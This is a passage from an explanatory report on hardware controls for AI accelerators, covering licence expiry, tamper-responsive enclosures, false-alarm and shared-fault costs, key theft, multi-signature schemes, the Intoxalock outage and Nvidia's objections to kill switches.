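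The complete systems exist only as designs or simulations. In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Nobody has reported putting Petrie's security blocks on an AI chip, and Ma and Forzani tested their throttle only in a simulator.

Firmware licensing should be the quickest method to build. In 2024 Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year in the best case. But the H100 accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, so nobody else can install a licence check on it, and Nvidia opposes built-in controls. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster's proposal to stop unlicensed chips from starting up would be technically more complex than location checks.

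A retrofit would depend less on the chip's designer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests replacing a server's network card with one that monitors and controls the accelerator's traffic. But a thief could probably replace the card too, unless a secure enclosure protected it.

The same report's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with built-in protections to take over frontier AI work consists of one to four years to add the features to all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to become uncompetitive. If manufacturers started now, the changeover would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

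The estimate of how quickly older chips become uncompetitive assumes the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slowed, unprotected chips would remain useful at the frontier for longer. Even after the changeover, they could run smaller models, and no regulator could disable them by withholding a licence.

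## Denial of service through alarms and disabling signals

A circuit that destroys an accelerator when a thief opens its case can also destroy it when a sensor fails, and a chip that needs a licence to run will stop if the licence server goes down. A denial-of-service attack makes equipment unavailable to its users, and an accident can have the same effect. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore sets two security goals: to stop unauthorised use and to keep anyone from using the mechanism against legitimate users.

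### What independent false alarms would cost

The following example is illustrative, because nobody has published a false-alarm rate for an accelerator enclosure. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators in enclosures of eight, and each enclosure destroys its contents when it detects tampering. If each enclosure has one false alarm per 1,000 years on average, the yearly loss is

(100,000 / 8) × (1 / 1,000) × 8 = 100 accelerators

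Each year, 12 or 13 of the 12,500 enclosures would fire by mistake, and each would destroy eight accelerators. If each enclosure were a rack of 72 accelerators, the same false-alarm rate per enclosure would also destroy about 100 accelerators a year, but in one or two batches of 72. A rack would probably have more sensors, though, and therefore more false alarms.

Ordinary faults would require replacing more accelerators, about 450 a year in a fleet of 100,000 at the 0.45% replacement rate used earlier. That rate is based on counts in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), which reports that operators at one supercomputing centre replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days. With only six replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.97%, or 160 to 970 accelerators a year.

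At about $550,000 for an eight-accelerator server, the false alarms would cost about $7 million a year, or 0.1% of the fleet's price. Over five years that adds up to 0.5%, a quarter to a half of the extra cost that Petrie and Aarne consider ordinarily acceptable for the whole protection system.

A rate of one false alarm per 1,000 enclosure-years would be tolerable but hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher, a manufacturer would have to run about 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm. The longest radio-sensor test described earlier covered one server for ten days.

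### Faults that every enclosure shares

The calculation above assumes that enclosures fail independently. But enclosures of the same model run the same firmware, contain sensors from the same supplier and have batteries of about the same age. If a shared fault tripped all 12,500 enclosures, the operator would lose 100,000 accelerators at once, as many as independent false alarms would destroy in 1,000 years.

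Even a 1% yearly chance of such a fault would mean an average loss of 1,000 accelerators a year, ten times the loss from independent alarms. The average also understates the harm, because an operator can keep a hundred spare accelerators but can't keep a second fleet in reserve.

The supercomputing centre's records show how much shared systems matter. Of the eight outages of the whole machine that Cui and colleagues list, three came from network problems, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. GPU errors were frequent but caused none of these outages.

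Existing security modules already carry some of these risks. IBM warns in its installation manual for the 4769, a module on an expansion card, that if tampering "or accident" triggers a sensor, the card erases its device key and becomes permanently inoperable. The manual gives temperature and battery guidelines for protecting the key. For an older card, IBM (2009) warns that losing battery power has the same result, and the procedure for disabling the card is to remove its two batteries. A bank can replace a few dead cards, but a data centre whose enclosures worked this way would have to replace thousands of batteries on time to avoid the same failure.

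A faulty update could also affect every enclosure. In the flexHEG design, a chip that misses a regular firmware update stops working, so its owner can't delay a new version to see whether it causes trouble elsewhere. A version that misread the sensors could reach the whole fleet within one update interval, perhaps three months. Rollback protection prevents reinstalling the older version that worked, so the manufacturer has to sign a corrected version, and the chip must still be able to install it. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an update could also change the rules for accepting later updates, so a mistake there might lock out the people entitled to fix it.

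Releasing an update to 1% of chips and waiting a week would catch many such mistakes. But if the update closes a security hole, the other 99% stay exposed for that week, while attackers can study the update to find out what it fixes.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests another defence, which is to put guarantee processors from several manufacturers in each device and compare their results. It warns that this may make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip. A majority vote among three processors prevents one bad processor from stopping the chip on its own, but the enclosure then has to hold all three.

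### Alarms that someone provokes

An attacker who only wants to cause damage may try to set off the sensors. The tamper circuit that Petrie and colleagues propose has no outside connection, so the attacker would have to reach each enclosure. At one minute each, tripping all 12,500 would take nearly nine days of continuous work, and the staff would notice long before that. The lack of an outside connection also means that a regulator can't use the circuit to disable a smuggled chip from a distance.

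A circuit with no network connection still responds to its surroundings. Someone who took control of a building's cooling system could warm every rack, and sensors that treated rapid warming as tampering might all trigger. The permitted range should therefore include the temperatures a cooling failure would cause.

Designers can also require two different kinds of sensor to detect a problem before the enclosure does anything irreversible. Suppose an enclosure has three sensors, each with one false alarm a year. If any one of them can trigger the response, errors will trigger it about three times a year. If two have to fire within a minute of each other, independent errors will trigger it about once in 90,000 years. But an intruder would then have to disable two sensors instead of three, and a shared cause such as a power surge could still set off two together.

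An attacker can also provoke false alarms to prepare for a theft. After ten in a week, staff may lower the sensitivity or stop checking. Requiring a second person to approve any change to the settings makes staff less likely to lower the sensitivity, but it doesn't make them more willing to check each alarm.

### How long a licence should last

With expiring licences, an attacker can stop chips without touching them or breaking any cryptography. The attacker could flood the licence server with traffic or cut a site's connection until the licences expire.

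If a licence lasts *L* days, a diverted chip can run for up to *L* days after the regulator stops renewing the licence, and an honest operator can keep running through an outage of at most *L* days. The table shows the effect of different licence lengths, assuming that chips work for five years and that owners renew at the last moment, with expiry dates spread evenly over time.

| Licence length | Share of its working life a diverted chip can still run | Honest chips stopped at some point in an eight-day outage |
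|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05% | All |
| 7 days | 0.4% | All |
| 30 days | 1.6% | 27% |
| 90 days | 4.9% | 9% |

A long licence is nearly as effective against smuggling as a short one, because a buyer in China who gets only 30 days of use from a chip has probably made a bad purchase. A regulator trying to halt a dangerous training run needs much shorter licences, because the run might finish within a month. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* addresses this kind of emergency and suggests licences that last for days.

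Owners can prepare for an outage by renewing early. Someone who renews a 30-day licence every day always has at least 29 days left when an outage begins. Each new licence has to replace the remaining time instead of adding to it, or owners could stockpile years of permission. Daily renewal also requires about 30 times as many signatures as renewing every 30 days.

These figures assume that the chips stay on. In Petrie's design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, so even a brief power cut during an outage of the licence service would leave a whole site idle. Errors could also idle individual machines. Cui and colleagues recorded a critical error about every 12 days on the average H100 server and about every six days on the average A100 server. Some of these errors require a reboot, which might also clear the allowance. Keeping the allowance in permanent memory would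 solve this, but an attacker might then restore an old copy.

For long network outages, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes using a satellite link or carrying the nonces and licences on storage devices. A site with 100,000 chips would have about a gigabyte of nonces, which would fit on a memory stick. The courier has to return with new licences before the old ones expire, and a chip that restarts in the meantime may generate a new nonce that its licence doesn't match. Firmware licences are easier to deliver because they name the chip and need no fresh nonce. In both cases, the authoriser needs staff who can recognise a genuine courier, because a smuggler could also bring a request on a memory stick.

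### The Intoxalock outage

In March 2026, a failed renewal service at Intoxalock stopped thousands of cars in the United States. The company makes breath-testing devices that prevent a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Courts and licensing authorities require such devices for some drivers. Intoxalock serves about 150,000 drivers in 46 states, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026).

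The devices need regular calibration at a service centre, and a car with an overdue device won't start. CT Mirror (2026) reports that after a cyberattack on 14 March, Intoxalock paused some of its systems as a precaution and could not complete calibrations. Four days later it set up a process to give affected customers a ten-day extension, and it resumed normal service on 22 March. An auto shop in Maine told a local television station that its car park had been full for at least a week.

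Some drivers in Connecticut have to calibrate every 25 to 30 days. If all drivers there did, nearly a quarter would have come due in the first week. Intoxalock put the figure at 7% to 10% of its roughly 6,000 customers in the state, or 420 to 600 people, which suggests that most had longer intervals. As in the table above, fewer users come due during the outage when licences are longer.

Several features of this case also apply to AI chips. The devices were working and the drivers had done nothing wrong. The company switched off systems itself to limit the damage, so the attacker may not have intended to stop any cars. A licensing authority that suspected a break-in would face the same choice, since it could hardly keep signing licences while an intruder might control the signing system. It would need a way to grant extensions that didn't depend on the systems it had shut down.

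A data centre has technicians who can renew licences early and send a courier, which most drivers could not do. But cars fail one at a time, whereas a large training run may need thousands of accelerators to work together, so losing 7% of them could halt the whole job until the operator rearranged it. If a whole cluster went into service on the same day, its licences might also expire on the same day unless the regulator staggered them.

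Some systems allow no grace period. In late 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working after a fault in their satellite security system, according to ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025). Losing the connection alone put a car at risk of immobilisation. Some owners got their cars going again by disabling or rebooting the security module. The owner of a tamper-responsive accelerator could not do that, because disabling the protection counts as an attack even when the owner does it.

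### Stolen and destroyed keys

A thief who steals the key that signs "off" commands can disable every chip those commands can reach. Most of those chips would belong to honest owners, because smugglers can block incoming messages.

A thief who steals the licence key can keep any chip running, including smuggled ones, but can't shut one down. In Petrie's design, the authoriser's public key is part of the chip's wiring, so the regulator can't replace it after a theft, and the off-switch would be permanently useless on those chips.

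*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licence key would permanently disable the chips. It recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, with hardware security modules and strict physical access controls, but each backup is another copy that a thief could find.

Requiring several parties to sign can reduce both risks. If *n* parties each hold a key and a licence needs signatures from any *m* of them, a thief needs *m* keys, and licensing stops only if *n* − *m* + 1 parties lose their keys or refuse to sign.

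| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Losses or refusals that stop all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If each party had an independent 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, requiring all five signatures would create a 5% chance that licensing stopped for good. Requiring only three would reduce the chance to about one in 100,000. Real losses would be less independent, especially if all five parties used the same model of security module.

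A high signature threshold for "off" commands protects owners, because more parties have to agree before anyone's chip stops. A high threshold for licences protects against theft, but it also lets a smaller group stop everyone's chips by not signing.

Several signers also cost more than one. Each needs a secure site and enough equipment to sign every renewal, which could mean hundreds of thousands of signatures a second. Signing at that rate has to be automatic. If each signer's software approves whatever the first signer approved, the extra signatures add little protection.

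*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also recommends a different licence key for each batch of chips. If one key covers 100,000 chips and has a 1% chance of being lost each year, the operator has the same chance of losing the whole fleet. With 20 keys for 5,000 chips each, the average loss is the same, but losing the whole fleet becomes extremely unlikely as long as the keys are kept in separate places. The chance of losing at least one batch in a year rises to 18%, so batch keys need backups even more than a single key does.

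### A government that withholds permission

A government that controls the licences can stop a foreign customer's chips without hacking anything. If an American agency were the only authoriser, it could refuse to renew an ally's licences during a trade dispute, and the ally's data centres would shut down within *L* days. The threat alone might win a concession.

Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the system would be working as designed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves open how an authoriser should decide, and says only that the authoriser could be a domestic regulator or the countries in an international agreement.

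Petrie and colleagues would let the parties choose who sets the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. If the seller's and buyer's governments both had to sign, either could still cut the chips off by refusing. If one signature were enough, the buyer's government could license smuggled chips. Requiring two signatures out of three would avoid both problems, but only if the two governments could agree on a third party.

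Another option is to limit what the authoriser can block. The rules that Petrie and colleagues list include workloads that a chip would always allow, which could let a hospital's image analysis continue through a dispute. Smugglers could run the same workloads, so the exemption would have to exclude anything close to large-scale training, and the guarantee processor would have to reliably distinguish exempt workloads from excluded ones.

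Longer licences help here too, because ninety days is enough time to negotiate or to move some work to other hardware. Customers may still prefer chips that nobody can switch off. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that even tracking requirements could push buyers towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The power to stop a chip gives buyers a much stronger reason to switch.

### Matching the response to the evidence

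A single suspicious reading doesn't have to destroy anything. The enclosure can respond in steps and keep the irreversible ones for strong evidence.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a real intruder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A technician's visit | Continue until someone arrives |
| Pause | Lost computing time, plus any work since the last saved copy | Work on hardware that still contains its secrets |
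| Erase keys | Time to inspect the machine and load new keys | Use or resell the accelerators |
| Destroy | Eight accelerators | Very little |

In the earlier example, pausing for a day after each false alarm would mean losing 100 of 36.5 million accelerator-days a year. That is far less than ordinary downtime. Cui and colleagues found that the average GPU server was available about 99.5% of the time, and at that rate a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose more than 180,000 accelerator-days a year.

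Pausing is therefore a good response to weak evidence of diversion, but it protects model weights poorly, because an intruder who knows the machine only pauses can continue the attack while the weights are still in memory. Where weights are at risk, erasing keys at the first credible sign of intrusion makes more sense, provided the owner has another copy of the model.

A device can also erase more keys than necessary. A false alarm permanently disables IBM's card because the card erases the device key it needs to operate. An accelerator that erased only the keys to stored weights could be back in service the same day. If it also erased its identity key, it might still compute, but it could no longer sign the statements a regulator might demand before renewing its licence. Someone would then have to send it back to the factory or install a new identity under supervision.

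Destruction may not be worth the risk in a guarded data centre, where staff can reach a machine within minutes. An operator could leave the destruction feature off there and turn it on for shipping, but a regulator who suspected the operator would not want to allow that choice.

### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

Nvidia argues against disabling mechanisms in its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the post in August 2025, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

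Nvidia's central argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that no one weakness can shut down a system, but a kill switch adds a weakness that can, and it is permanent if it is part of the hardware. Nvidia notes that its GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could do great harm. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the same point about health care and critical infrastructure, and adds that lives could be at risk if those systems cannot safely shut down or switch to a backup.

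Nvidia also notes that governments and industry worked together to remove the danger when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors. It argues that the law rightly requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them, and cites the Clipper chip as an example of what happens when a government asks for a vulnerability. It rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because the phone's owner chooses whether to use it.

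Much of the post criticizes mechanisms that work without the user's knowledge. Petrie and colleagues instead propose a fully open design that any party could inspect. This addresses the objection to secrecy, but a kill switch could still disable customers' chips even if they knew all about it.

The argument about a single point of failure is stronger. The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design all need permission from the same authoriser, so if it stops signing licences, every block on every chip eventually locks. Quorums, backups and long licences make this less likely, but the chips still depend on the authoriser.

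The argument in Nvidia's post is weakest against a local tamper response. A remote attacker can't send commands to a circuit with no outside connection, so the comparison with a car dealer's remote control doesn't apply. The main dangers of a local response are false alarms and shared faults, which the post doesn't discuss.

Supporters of location checks partly agree with Nvidia. The CAIS Action Fund says it doesn't want kill switches either. It argues that software for timing a chip's replies could not disable the chip, which would keep running even if someone moved it to another country. On this view, a regulator should track chips to find smuggled ones and leave the response to investigators.

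Advocates of licensing would reply that investigators can't seize a chip in a Chinese data centre. Nvidia's preferred alternative, optional software under the user's control, wouldn't help there either, because a smuggler will remove it. But making a control impossible for smugglers to remove also prevents honest owners from removing it when it malfunctions. Restricting the control to data-centre accelerators would protect the CT scanner, but not a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service running on those accelerators.
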